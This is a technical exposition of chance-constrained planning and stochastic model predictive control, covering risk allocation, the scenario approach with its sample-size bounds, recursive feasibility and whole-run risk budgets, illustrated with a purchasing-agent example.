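The test used a simulated vehicle that had to stay inside one region, avoid an obstacle and reach a target. The planner looked ten steps ahead, chose among 125 feedback laws and divided a total risk of 15% among the predicted positions. With the obstacle, the reciprocal version took 0.35 seconds per plan on average, the logarithmic version 4.9 and the square-root version 9.2, while solving a separate problem for each of the 125 laws took 224 seconds. Without the obstacle, the times were 0.31, 0.38, 0.73 and 1.4 seconds, in the same order. The planner used five or six different laws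 during a run, which suggests that no single law was best throughout.

The timings come from one simulated run in each setting. The model's time step appears to be 0.1 seconds. If so, even the fastest version was too slow to control the vehicle in real time. For convenience, the paper fixes the risk shares for the control inputs and the final position at 1% each instead of optimising them. It does not compare the failure rate with the 15% limit, and it leaves open whether the planner can always find another acceptable plan at the next step.

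### Recovering what Boole's inequality gives away

Even the best shares leave part of the risk budget unused when failures overlap. One remedy is to estimate the overlap. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (Jia, Hug and Shen, 2020) does this for a power grid with uncertain wind, where several lines may overload at once. The procedure first solves the problem with equal shares, then simulates the resulting plan under 20,000 wind forecast errors and counts how often each line overloads, alone and together with others. The sum of the individual overload probabilities exceeds the probability that at least one line overloads by some amount E, so the procedure raises the total budget from ε to ε + E. It divides this new budget in proportion to how often each line overloaded, solves again, and repeats until the cost settles.

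On a standard test grid with a 5% limit, generation cost 30,863 with no joint constraint, 33,124 with equal shares and 32,273 with the new method. The new method removed about 38% of the cost that the constraint added under equal shares. Most of this improvement came from the unequal shares rather than the estimate of E. However, the new method has a weaker guarantee, because the true failure rate exceeds ε if the samples overstate the overlap. The paper also does not prove that the procedure converges.

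Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, give an alternative for Gaussian noise that needs no samples. They rewrite the noise as independent components and require each one to stay within an interval. Because the components are independent, the probability that all of them stay within their intervals is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. The planner then divides the risk among the noise components instead of among the constraints, which helps when many constraints depend on the same few disturbances. This method was less conservative than Boole's inequality in their two control examples.

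*Dynamic programming* can avoid the approximation. It works backwards from the last step and computes the best action for every state the system might be in. For the purchasing agent, the current balance captures all the effects of past overruns that matter for the future, so the ten-dimensional integral splits into ten one-dimensional ones. The joint constraint adds only the flag that records a past violation to the state.

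*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses such a flag to compute optimal policies and measures how much Boole's inequality increases control cost. It compares these policies with those from the dynamic-programming method of Ono, Pavone and colleagues, which adds a penalty for every step spent in violation. In one example, a vehicle moves at constant speed through random disturbances, and the lowest-cost positions are off limits. When the vehicle had to stay safe with probability 60%, the optimal policy had a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the older method. When the required probability was only 10%, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. The gap shrinks as the requirement approaches 100%, provided that complete safety is achievable. Boole's inequality is therefore often good enough for the small violation levels that most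 users want.

That proviso matters in their fishery example, where the goal is to catch as much as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above a critical level throughout with probability 75%. Boole's inequality is so conservative here that the older method would find no acceptable policy. Even with the older method's penalty adjusted to reach a true 75%, its policy caught 122 units of fish, compared with 130 for the exact method.

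Exact dynamic programming is practical only for small problems. The vehicle example used a 50 by 50 grid for two position coordinates. Ten coordinates at the same resolution would need nearly 10¹⁷ cells.

The optimal policies also behave in ways few users would want. Once the vehicle has entered the forbidden area, the run counts as a failure whatever happens next, so the policy stops avoiding the area and only minimises cost. In the fishery, once the stock has fallen below the critical level, the policy catches whatever is left. Schmid and colleagues warn that an optimal policy may even break a constraint on purpose when staying safe would add too much to the cost it minimises. Penalising every step in violation gives the controller a reason to return to safety, but in the fishery it led the policy to limit its catch until near the end and then deliberately collapse the stock. A purchasing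 agent that optimised the company's joint constraint exactly would have no reason to stop spending after its first overdraft. If the company wants the agent to recover from an overdraft, it has to add that as a separate requirement.

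## Replacing the probability with sampled scenarios

The margins so far all rest on some description of the noise, such as a Gaussian distribution or a known mean and variance. The *scenario approach* needs only samples. The designer draws N i.i.d. scenarios and looks for the cheapest decision that satisfies the constraint in all of them:

minimise c(x) subject to f(x, δ_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

where x is a list of d decision variables, c is the cost and δ_i is the i-th scenario. This is an ordinary optimisation problem, called the *scenario program*, and it contains no probabilities.

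For the purchasing agent, one scenario is a complete run of ten overruns. The only decision is the reserve, so d = 1. For each scenario, the company can compute the smallest reserve that keeps the balance at or above zero after every purchase. This is nearly always the total of the ten overruns, because the balance is usually lowest after the last purchase. The scenario program then picks the largest of these N reserves. It needs no risk allocation, because the no-overdraft constraint applies to each run as a whole.

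### How many scenarios are enough

Suppose a reserve q would fail in exactly 5% of runs. The scenario program picks a reserve below q only if all N scenarios require less than q. Each does so with probability 0.95, so all N do with probability 0.95^N. With 270 scenarios, this is just below 10⁻⁶. A company that sets its reserve to the highest of 270 requirements therefore has a guarantee with ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, whatever the distribution of the overruns.

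Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, gave the first explicit bound of this kind for problems with many decision variables. The sharpest general form comes from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. Let V be the probability that the solution of the scenario program violates the constraint in a new scenario. If the problem is convex and has a unique solution, then

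P(V > ε) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i},

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The designer picks N so that the right-hand side is at most β. With d = 1, the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^N, as in the example. If several solutions tie, a fixed rule for choosing among them restores the result.

The constraint must be convex in the decision but can depend on the uncertain quantities in any way. The number of uncertain quantities doesn't appear in the formula, so a run with ten thousand random prices needs no more scenarios than a run with ten.

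Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 1,650 random points in a plane. They draw the narrowest straight strip, measured vertically, that contains all the points. The strip has three decision variables (its slope, height and width). According to the formula, the probability that the strip misses more than 1% of the underlying distribution is about 10⁻⁵. An earlier bound on this probability was 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

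The two error probabilities have very different prices. The table gives the number of scenarios that the purchasing agent needs.

| Confidence failure β | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 135 | 688 | 6,905 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 270 | 1,375 | 13,809 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 405 | 2,062 | 20,713 |

At ε = 5%, each additional scenario multiplies the chance that a bad reserve survives by 0.95, so making β ten times smaller takes about 45 more scenarios. Making ε ten times smaller takes about ten times as many scenarios in total. An event that happens once in a thousand runs is usually missing from a sample of a few hundred, and no calculation can recover it. It therefore makes sense to set β low enough to ignore and to choose ε carefully.

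More decision variables also require more scenarios, because an optimiser with more freedom can fit its decision more closely to the particular sample. Geng and Xie give a convenient sufficient condition:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, this requires about 950 scenarios at d = 10, while the exact sum requires only 643. In both versions, each decision variable adds roughly 40 scenarios, which is practical for ten variables but not for the millions of weights in a neural network.

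### Support scenarios and the proof

A *support scenario* is one whose removal changes the solution. For the purchasing agent, only the scenario with the highest requirement is a support scenario. The company could delete any of the other 269 without affecting the reserve.

A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support scenarios. Campi and Garatti give the example of the smallest disc that contains a set of points, which has three decision variables (two for the centre and one for the radius). Three points on the edge may determine the disc. Sometimes two points at opposite ends of a diameter are enough, and then there are only two support scenarios.

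The proof starts with what Campi and Garatti call *fully supported* problems, which always have exactly d support scenarios. Solving the program with only the first d of the N scenarios gives a solution with some violation probability α. These d scenarios are the support scenarios of the full problem exactly when that solution also satisfies the other N − d, which happens with probability (1 − α)^{N−d}.

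There are C(N, d) groups of d scenarios, all equally likely to be the support group, and exactly one of them is. The average of (1 − α)^{N−d} over the random draw must therefore be 1/C(N, d). This holds for every N from d upwards, and only one distribution of α satisfies all these equations, namely P(α ≤ a) = a^d. The probability that the full solution violates the constraint too often is then

C(N, d) ∫_ε^1 (1 − α)^{N−d} d α^{d−1} dα,

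where the d before α^{d−1} is the number of decision variables. Integrating by parts gives the sum in the theorem. For fully supported problems the theorem is an equality, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. Campi and Garatti show that problems with fewer support scenarios can only do better.

### Discarding scenarios at a known price

The guarantee for the purchasing agent is exact, but the reserve is much higher than it needs to be. If the overruns are Gaussian, the highest of 270 requirements is about 9 on average, whereas a reserve of 5.2 would meet the 5% limit. With the higher reserve, the agent would overdraw in 1/271 of runs on average, or 0.37%. The excess comes from requiring near certainty that the limit holds after seeing so few runs.

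Collecting more scenarios and satisfying them all makes this worse. The highest of 2,000 requirements is nearly 11 on average. The company can instead use the extra data to ignore some of the worst runs. Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A scenario approach for non-convex control design*, state the price. If the designer decides in advance to discard r scenarios, the guarantee holds when

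C(r + d − 1, r) Σ_{i=0}^{r+d−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β.

With 2,000 scenarios, ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, the purchasing agent may discard the 56 worst runs. It then sets its reserve to the 57th highest requirement, which is about 6.0 for Gaussian overruns. The agent overdraws in about 2.8% of runs on average, with the same guarantee as before.

The designer may choose which scenarios to discard after looking at them. The first factor in the formula accounts for this freedom. It equals 1 when d = 1, since the best choice is obvious, but grows quickly with d. With ten decision variables, the designer could discard only 25 of the 2,000 scenarios. Finding the best ones to discard is a hard combinatorial problem, so in practice designers remove scenarios one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the cost the most.

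A smoother alternative is to let the optimiser violate any scenario but penalise it for doing so. *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (Garatti and Campi, 2020) studies a scheme in which the penalty is a weight ρ times the size of the violation. A large ρ enforces every scenario, while a small ρ allows violations that lower the objective value. The designer doesn't have to fix the number of violated scenarios in advance, so the guarantee can only be given after the problem is solved.

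### Judging the risk afterwards

The theorem allows for d support scenarios because the designer doesn't know how many there will be. The *wait-and-judge* method solves the program first, counts the support scenarios, and then computes the risk from that count. In the version that Wooding and colleagues use in their toolbox, the count k is the size of the smallest set of scenarios that reproduces the solution. If the scheme allows violations, every violated scenario belongs to the set. The upper limit on the risk is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

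(β/N) Σ_{i=k}^{N−1} C(i, k) t^{i−k} = C(N, k) t^{N−k}.

This limit is false with probability at most β, even though k itself depends on which scenarios were drawn.

Suppose the company lets the agent choose ten purchase sizes separately, with equal sizes as the rule for breaking ties. Now d = 10, and the theorem requires 643 scenarios for a 5% limit. But only the final balance matters, as before, so a single scenario determines the whole plan. With k = 1, the same 643 scenarios certify a limit of 3.0%. If there had been ten support scenarios, the maximum possible, the certified limit would have been 5.9%, slightly worse than the 5% that the designer could have claimed in advance. Waiting to count the support scenarios before claiming a limit helps when a problem has many variables but few support scenarios. It doesn't help with a single reserve, where k is always 1.

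If the certified limit is too high, Geng and Xie suggest collecting more scenarios and trying again until it is low enough. But each attempt has its own chance of producing a false certificate, so a designer who plans up to five attempts should give each one a fifth of β.

Wooding and colleagues also give a lower limit on the risk, which can show that a decision is too cautious. The lower limit requires the extra assumption that only one set of support scenarios exists. A scenario that appears twice in the data breaks this assumption, because either copy can replace the other in the set.

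Sometimes a solver can handle only a fraction of the available scenarios. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) points out that wait-and-judge ignores the rest. Its own method tests the finished decision on them to tighten the estimate of the decision's risk.

Counting the support scenarios can take too much computation. For controllers that repeatedly solve similar problems, Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, estimate the count indirectly. In a fully supported problem, the violation probability follows a Beta distribution whose shape depends only on N and d. They replace d with an unknown number θ and fit it to the measured violation probabilities of earlier solutions. In one example, they plan a path through 100 points in a plane while avoiding obstacles in 20 sampled positions.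 The problem has 200 decision variables, so the original theorem gives no useful bound with only 20 scenarios. The method needs a reliable measurement of each earlier solution's risk, which may take many more samples than the planning did. Their convergence proof covers only problems with a fixed number of support scenarios.

### Problems that are not convex

Many planning problems, such as steering around an obstacle or choosing between two suppliers, are not convex. According to Geng and Xie (2019), in *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach*, convexity matters to the theorem only because it limits the number of support scenarios to d. If the designer can find another limit h, and the support scenarios alone give the same solution as the full set, the theorem holds with h in place of d.

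Their application is deciding which power stations to switch on, given uncertain demand and wind. The on/off decisions make the problem non-convex. But with a single time period, the stations only have to cover the largest shortfall among the scenarios, so there is at most one support scenario, however many stations there are.

Other non-convex problems have no useful limit on the number of support scenarios. Grammatico and colleagues construct one with three decision variables in which every scenario is a support scenario. The task is to find the lowest point that lies above an upside-down cone and also above N planes, which tilt in evenly spaced directions around the cone's axis. The lowest points are on the cone, in the gaps between neighbouring planes. Removing any plane widens a gap and exposes a lower point. If h = N, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of a bad decision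 is at most 1.

Their own method covers problems in which the uncertain constraints are convex but something else, such as the cost, is not. It solves M simpler convex scenario programs and then searches over all weighted averages of their solutions. With ten variables, M = 20 and the simplest choice of subproblems, it needs about 5,850 scenarios to reach ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, nine times as many as in the convex case. But the guarantee applies to every decision in the search region, including one returned by a solver that stops before finding the optimum.

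Statistical learning theory gives guarantees for all feasible decisions without requiring convexity. Its sample sizes depend on the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns of success and failure the decisions can produce. With a VC dimension of 10, the formula that Grammatico and colleagues quote requires about 5,500 scenarios for the same ε and β. But the VC dimension is often hard to calculate and can be infinite, in which case the formula gives no finite sample size.

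Judging the risk afterwards avoids the need for any limit in advance. A result described by Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019), in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, applies to any set of k scenarios from which the same algorithm reaches the same result as from all N. The risk is then at most

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N C(N, k)))^{1/(N−k)}

with probability at least 1 − β. The algorithm may even stop at a local optimum, a decision that no small change can improve. For 643 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 4.1% when k = 1 and 10.4% when k = 10, compared with 3.0% and 5.9% from the newer formula above. The newer wait-and-judge theory also extends well beyond convex problems, as Wooding and colleagues note.

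The difficulty is then finding a small enough set. In a convex problem, the designer can usually look for scenarios that the solution only just satisfies. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that in non-convex problems, a scenario can belong to the set even though the solution satisfies it with room to spare. For example, an obstacle may block a shorter route on the left, while the chosen route on the right is far from it. Geng and colleagues know of no general way to find the smallest set except by trying all 2^N subsets. A larger set is still valid but gives a weaker limit, so the designer can remove scenarios one at a time, solve again, and leave out each one whose removal doesn't change the solution. Pick-to-Learn, a training method for neural networks covered later, builds such a set during training.

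Some of the remaining gaps may be permanent. In *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025) studied games between players with opposing goals. They found a fundamental obstacle to a tight bound when the players' sets of options are not convex, and proved a looser bound instead.

### What the scenarios say about the worst case

A decision that works in every sampled scenario may not work in the worst case. In *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case*, Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019) show how wrong it can be to assume that it does. They study problems in which the designer wants the lowest worst-case cost, and they estimate it using the highest cost among the scenarios.

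In one example, each scenario is a list of 20 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If s is the largest of their absolute values, the cost of decision x is xs − s², where x lies between 0 and 1. The best decision is x = 0, and its worst-case cost is 0, which occurs when all 20 numbers are zero. The chance that all 20 have absolute values below 0.5 is about one in a million. Even with a million scenarios, the smallest s is therefore typically around 0.5, and the estimated worst-case cost is about −0.25. This is a large error, since possible costs all lie between −1 and 1. The problem is convex, so non-convexity doesn't cause the error.

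The Campi–Garatti theorem still holds here, with the estimated cost as a second decision variable. With a million scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, it guarantees that a new scenario exceeds the estimate with probability below 0.002%. When a scenario does exceed the estimate, however, the excess can be large. The number of uncertain quantities had no effect on the violation probability, but it matters a great deal for the worst case. In *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) bound the gap between the estimated and worst-case costs, and the number of scenarios their bound requires grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities.

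Assif and colleagues also show that the estimate may never converge to the true value. Suppose that x can be any number, θ is Gaussian, and the cost is −1 when x is at least 1 below θ and 0 when x is at or above θ. For any finite set of scenarios, the optimiser can choose an x at least 1 below every sampled θ and report a cost of −1. But the true worst-case cost of every x is 0, because θ can always be lower, so the estimate stays wrong however many scenarios are drawn. In general, convergence fails when the designer can find decisions whose bad outcomes are arbitrarily rare. Assif and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the set of decisions is closed and bounded, and under further conditions they give a sample size that also works for non-convex problems. These results concern the estimated cost and do not affect the limits on violation probability.

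### Which distribution the certificate is about

The theorem holds for any distribution, but the scenarios and the future runs must come from the same one. Campi and Garatti note that this distribution is sometimes the real one and sometimes only expresses how much weight the designer gives to different cases. The formula is the same in both cases, but in the second, a violation level of 5% refers to 5% of the weight the designer assigned and doesn't predict how often violations will occur.

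The company's 500 old bills make only 50 complete runs of ten purchases, which at β = 10⁻⁶ certify a violation level of 24%. Shuffling the bills into thousands of artificial runs would destroy any connection between successive prices, and all the runs would reuse the same 500 bills, so the certificate would describe the shuffling procedure rather than real sequences of purchases.

A simulator has the same problem. It can produce 13,809 runs in seconds, enough to certify a violation level of 0.1%, but only for the simulated system. Suppose the company simulates 270 runs with independent Gaussian overruns and sets its reserve at 9. If the overruns actually all move together, as in the earlier example of a single supplier, the agent will overdraw in about 18% of runs. Neither ε = 5% nor β = 10⁻⁶ accounts for this error, and drawing more scenarios from the same simulator, or from a model learned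 from the same data, will not reveal it.

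## Replanning at every step and the guarantee over a whole run

The margins, risk shares and scenarios described so far apply to a single plan and assume that the agent carries it out to the end. Control engineers call a guarantee of this kind *open-loop*. But an MPC controller replans after every action, and each new plan has its own risk limit. A *closed-loop* guarantee applies to the whole run that results.

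Risk accumulates over the steps of a run, so an open-loop guarantee for every plan does not provide a closed-loop guarantee for the whole run. If the steps are independent and each carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 63% in 100 steps and 99.996% in 1,000. Schmid and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying in the safe region forever is zero.

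### Per step, on average, or over the whole mission

A designer can limit the probability of a violation at each step, the long-run fraction of steps in violation, or the probability of any violation during a whole run. The last is a joint chance constraint on the actual run instead of on one plan.

A 1% limit on the whole mission implies a 1% limit at each step, because a violation at any step is also a violation during the mission. A 1% limit at each step implies that the expected fraction of steps in violation is at most 1%. Neither implication works in reverse. As the calculation above shows, a controller can meet a 1% limit at each step and still have a much higher probability of a violation during the mission. A controller that always violates the constraint in the last ten of every 1,000 steps meets a 1% limit on the long-run fraction, but not a 1% limit at each step, because a violation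 is certain at those ten steps.

Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, designed a controller that limits the long-run fraction of steps that violate the constraint. At every step, it solves a scenario program with newly drawn scenarios and applies only the first action. It never applies the later actions, so only the constraint on the next state affects the violation rate. The number of support scenarios for that constraint is at most the number of control inputs, m, however long the horizon is. With N scenarios, the chance of a violation at the next step, averaged over the random draw of scenarios, is at most m/(N + 1).

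In an example with two inputs and a 10% limit on how often the constraint may be broken, 19 scenarios are enough. The controller broke the constraint 9.87% of the time in a simulation of 10,000 steps. Earlier scenario-based controllers needed about 400 scenarios for the same problem and broke the constraint about 0.05% of the time, so they were far more cautious than the limit required.

Nineteen scenarios give only a weak guarantee for any one step. By the scenario theorem, the probability of a draw that leaves the next-step risk above 10% can be as high as 42%. But the controller draws new scenarios at every step, so lucky and unlucky draws average out, and the paper proves that the long-run fraction of violations stays within the limit with probability 1. An agent that drew 19 scenarios once and kept reusing them would lose this guarantee.

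About a thousand violations in 10,000 steps may be acceptable for limits on room temperature or on stress in wind turbine blades, two of the paper's examples, but would be unacceptable for collisions. The proof also assumes that the planning problem has a solution at every step, which is often untrue.

### When no plan meets the limit

Suppose the purchasing agent must spend at least 8 on each purchase, and earlier overruns have left it with only 9 before the last purchase. Even the smallest purchase leaves a planned balance of 1, so the agent overdraws with probability 16%. No plan meets the company's 5% limit, so a solver that enforces the limit reports failure instead of returning an action.

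A planning problem has *recursive feasibility* if a solution now guarantees a solution at the next step. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues, 2015) explains why chance constraints tend to destroy this property. The probability of a violation at a given future time depends on the current state and the time remaining, so it changes from one step to the next even if the plan stays the same. With unbounded noise, a large enough disturbance can always push the system to a state from which no plan is acceptable.

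If the noise is bounded, the designer can prevent this by planning for the worst case. Lorenzen and colleagues add a constraint that keeps the next state, whatever the disturbance, in a region where another solution exists. Other controllers treat only the first disturbance probabilistically and plan for the worst case after that.

For unbounded noise, Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed *indirect feedback* in 2020. The method splits the state into a planned part and an error. The designer fixes the feedback law in advance, so the error does not depend on the planner's later choices. This lets the designer compute a *probabilistic reachable set* for each step before the run, which contains the error with probability at least 1 − ε. The planner tightens the constraints by the size of this set and applies them only to the planned part.

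At the next step, the planner checks the constraints from the state it had predicted and uses the measured state only to compare plans on the objective. The rest of the old plan therefore still satisfies the constraints, and with a suitable condition on the final state, the planner can always extend it by one step. The planned state meets the tightened constraints in every run, and the error stays inside its set with probability at least 1 − ε, so the real state meets the original constraint with at least that probability at each step.

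*Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to conditional value-at-risk and other risk measures. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (2024) extends it to nonlinear systems, using a method that needs about as much computation as ordinary MPC. Both guarantees apply to each step separately, not to the whole run.

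Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023), in *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, trace the difference between the two approaches to the moment from which they calculate the probability. Indirect feedback limits the risk at each step as seen from the start of the run. The worst-case approach limits it as seen from the latest measurement. Köhler and colleagues also propose a compromise that returns to the measured state every M steps. They compared the three on a simulated system with bounded noise:

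| Method | Violations (30% allowed) | Relative cost | Violations (10% allowed) | Average distance from limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect feedback | 27.1% | 1.00 | 9.5% | 0.0171 |
| Reset every M steps | 5.75% | 1.09 | 0.008% | 0.0041 |
| Worst case after the first step | 0.00% | 1.20 | 0.005% | 0.0006 |

Planning for the worst case was needlessly inefficient in the first test. In the second, where the aim was to stay as close to the limit as possible, it did best on both measures. Indirect feedback keeps a margin for all the noise that might have accumulated since the start, even when the latest measurement shows that little has.

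Another option is to accept that the limit sometimes can't be met. The method in *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues, 2020) first finds the actions with the lowest probability of a violation at the next step, then chooses the plan with the best objective value among those that start with one of these actions. The purchasing agent with a balance of 9 would spend 8 and accept the 16% risk. This method also avoids risks that bring almost no benefit, whereas an ordinary chance-constrained planner may take all the risk it is allowed for a trivial gain. However, it sets no fixed limit on the risk, minimizes the risk only at the next step, and relies on bounded noise for its proof of recursive feasibility.

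### Fixing the flat tyre

Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to any method that checks constraints from a predicted state when the measured one is known. If a driver already has a puncture, it doesn't help that the probability calculated before the trip was low. They also find it absurd that these methods require an acceptable state at the start of a run but tolerate an unacceptable one later.

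The purchasing agent shows why the first objection matters. It originally planned to hold back 5.2 and spend 9.48 on each purchase, and it predicted a balance of 14.68 before the last one. If the real balance is 9, a planner that checks the constraint using the predicted balance still allows a purchase of 9.48, and the agent has a 68% chance of overdrawing. Spending 8 would reduce this to 16%.

But Fiacchini and colleagues go too far when they call the earlier guarantee meaningless. If the agent always follows the original plan, it overdraws in 5% of all runs, as promised. In about 3% of runs, its balance is 9 or less before the last purchase. These runs account for roughly half of the overdrafts, and the 5% already includes them. This also answers the second objection, since a limit set at the start has to allow for some runs that go badly. A company with thousands of such agents can rely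 on the 5%, but a person deciding whether to approve the next purchase needs to know about the 68%.

The paper's own method always plans from the measured state. When no plan meets the limit, it enlarges the permitted region by as little as possible. For the purchasing agent, this means allowing an overdraft of up to about 0.65, so that a purchase of 8 stays within the enlarged limit with probability 95%. The problem now has a solution, but the chance of an overdraft is still 16%. The paper proves that the enlargement is not expected to grow from one step to the next, and that under further conditions its expected size shrinks until none is needed. These results are about averages and do not limit how many runs break the original constraint. The paper leaves limits over a whole mission to future work.

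In 1,000 simulations from a starting point well inside the permitted region, the new method had almost the same average cost as a method that falls back on predictions (2,951 compared with 2,956). From a starting point near the boundary, its average cost was about 23% lower (8,584 compared with 11,085). The new method had no limit on its first action in these tests. From a slightly more difficult starting point, adding a hard limit raised its average cost from 9,999 to 15,460, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with such a limit.

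### Keeping account of a whole-run limit

In the original purchasing problem, allowing a fresh 5% risk of overdrawing each time the agent replans does no harm. Nearly all the risk falls on the last purchase, so only the last plan's allowance matters, and the agent overdraws in 5% of runs. It leaves 1.6 unspent on average, instead of 5.2.

The result changes if every purchase can cause an overdraft. Suppose the company pays the agent in ten instalments of 10, one for each purchase, and settles the account after each purchase. The agent now overdraws whenever a purchase costs more than 10. The table compares three ways of counting the risk.

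| Accounting | Risk of first purchase | Risk of last purchase | Planned total spending | Chance of any overdraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh 5% for each purchase | 5% | 5% | 83.6 | 40% |
| Fresh 5% for all remaining purchases, divided equally | 0.5% | 5% | 77.2 | 13.8% |
| A single 5% budget that is used up | 0.5% | 0.5% | 74.2 | 4.9% |

In the second method, each new plan limits the risk for the rest of the run to 5%, without counting the risk the agent has already taken. This method is easy to mistake for the third because each plan's limit covers all the remaining steps.

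To preserve the whole-run limit, the agent must subtract each action's risk from its 5% budget when it takes the action, whatever happens afterwards. It can use what it has learned so far to choose how much to risk at each step, provided that the total never exceeds 5% in any run. By Boole's inequality, the chance of any overdraft is then at most 5%.

The agent has to subtract the full risk of each purchase from the risk it has left, even if the purchase didn't cause an overdraft. In 1,000 runs where the first purchase carries a 5% risk, about 50 overdraw, which is all the company allows. The other 950 can stay within the limit only if none of them overdraws later. If each takes another 5% risk because nothing has gone wrong, about 47 more will overdraw on the second purchase. Repeating this for all ten purchases gives the 40% in the first row of the table.

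After a purchase that doesn't overdraw the account, the risk allowed for the rest of the run is slightly higher than simple subtraction gives. If the first purchase carries a 0.5% risk, five of the 1,000 runs overdraw, and 45 of the remaining 995 may still do so, which is 4.52% instead of 4.5%. The agent can also save risk it doesn't take. If a supplier fixes the price of the third purchase in advance, that purchase carries no risk, and the agent can add its 0.5% to the risk allowed for later ones.

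A strict budget can still leave the agent without an acceptable action after bad luck. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) proposes a rule that avoids this. At each step, the planner recalculates the old plan's probability of finishing the mission safely from the measured state. It may switch to a new plan only if the new plan is at least as safe, or nearly so.

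In the original purchasing problem, the old plan starts with a 5% risk. If the first purchase costs 1.2 more than expected, the risk of continuing with that plan rises to 9.1%. If it costs 1.2 less, the risk falls to 1.6%. Averaged over all possible overruns, the risk is still 5%. The rule therefore lets the agent accept a 9.1% risk after the high cost but requires it to stay at or below 1.6% after the low one. An agent that accepted the higher risk in bad runs and went back to 5% in good ones would break the limit overall.

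The old plan always satisfies this rule, so the planner always has an acceptable option. The designer can also let each new plan be slightly less safe than the old one, which lowers the guarantee for the whole mission by a known amount. Wang and Gros simulated an 11-step mission in which the first plan had to be 98% safe and each of the ten later plans had to keep at least 99% of the previous plan's safety. This guarantees success with probability 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or 88.6%. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded, because the scenario-based planner was much more cautious than the rule required. Using scenarios also weakens the argument for recursive feasibility, since the old plan may fail in one of the newly sampled scenarios.

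Both kinds of accounting need a mission with an end, and the choice of end affects the total risk. If the company treats each month as a separate mission with a 5% limit on the chance of an overdraft, the agent gets a new risk allowance every month. If the months are independent and the agent uses the full allowance each time, the chance of at least one overdraft in a year is 46%.

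## Planning with a learned model of the dynamics

Risk accounting of this kind assumes that the agent calculates each risk correctly. If the agent has learned its model of the world from data, its risk estimates contain an error of unknown size, so the planner has to allow for that error as well as for chance.

### Noise and ignorance

Suppose the company's price list is out of date, so the purchasing agent's average overrun is unknown instead of zero. The company estimates the average from 50 old bills and corrects each planned purchase by the estimate. Individual overruns still have a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate has a standard error of 1/√50, or about 0.14.

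The noise in ten purchases has a variance of 10, as before. The error in the estimate is the same for every purchase, so ten purchases multiply it by ten and add a variance of 10²/50 = 2. The standard deviation of the total is then √12, and the reserve for a 5% limit rises from 5.2 to 5.7. More bills would reduce the variance due to estimation error but not the variance due to noise.

Estimation error matters more over longer runs because it stays constant, while noise partly cancels out. Over 1,000 purchases, the standard deviation is 31.6 from noise and 141 from estimation error.

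Adding the two variances gives a 5% overdraft rate averaged over all the files of bills the company might have had. A company whose estimate is one standard error too low overdraws in 8.8% of runs. To get a limit that holds for its own agent, the company can add a separate margin for estimation error. At β = 10⁻⁶, this margin is 6.7, which brings the reserve to 11.9 when added to the 5.2 for noise.

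### What the models learn and how they state their error

The corrected price list is a very simple case of *Bayesian linear regression*. The designer chooses a list of basis functions, such as a constant, the size of the purchase and its square, and assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics is a weighted sum of them. The data turn a Gaussian prior over the weights into a Gaussian posterior with a covariance matrix Σ. At a point where the basis functions have the values φ, the variance of the prediction is

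φᵀΣφ + σ²,

where φᵀΣφ is the model's ignorance and σ² is the noise.

A *Gaussian process* replaces the list of basis functions with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how strongly the values at two points should resemble each other. The posterior mean is the prediction, and the posterior standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them. With a fixed kernel, the standard deviation depends only on where the measurements were taken, so it is the same whether the predictions have been right or wrong. The assumed length scale, the distance over which values stay similar, therefore matters a great deal. With a common smooth kernel and one exact measurement, the standard deviation half a length scale away is 47% of its prior value. If the designer assumes a length scale twice as long, it is 25% at the same point.

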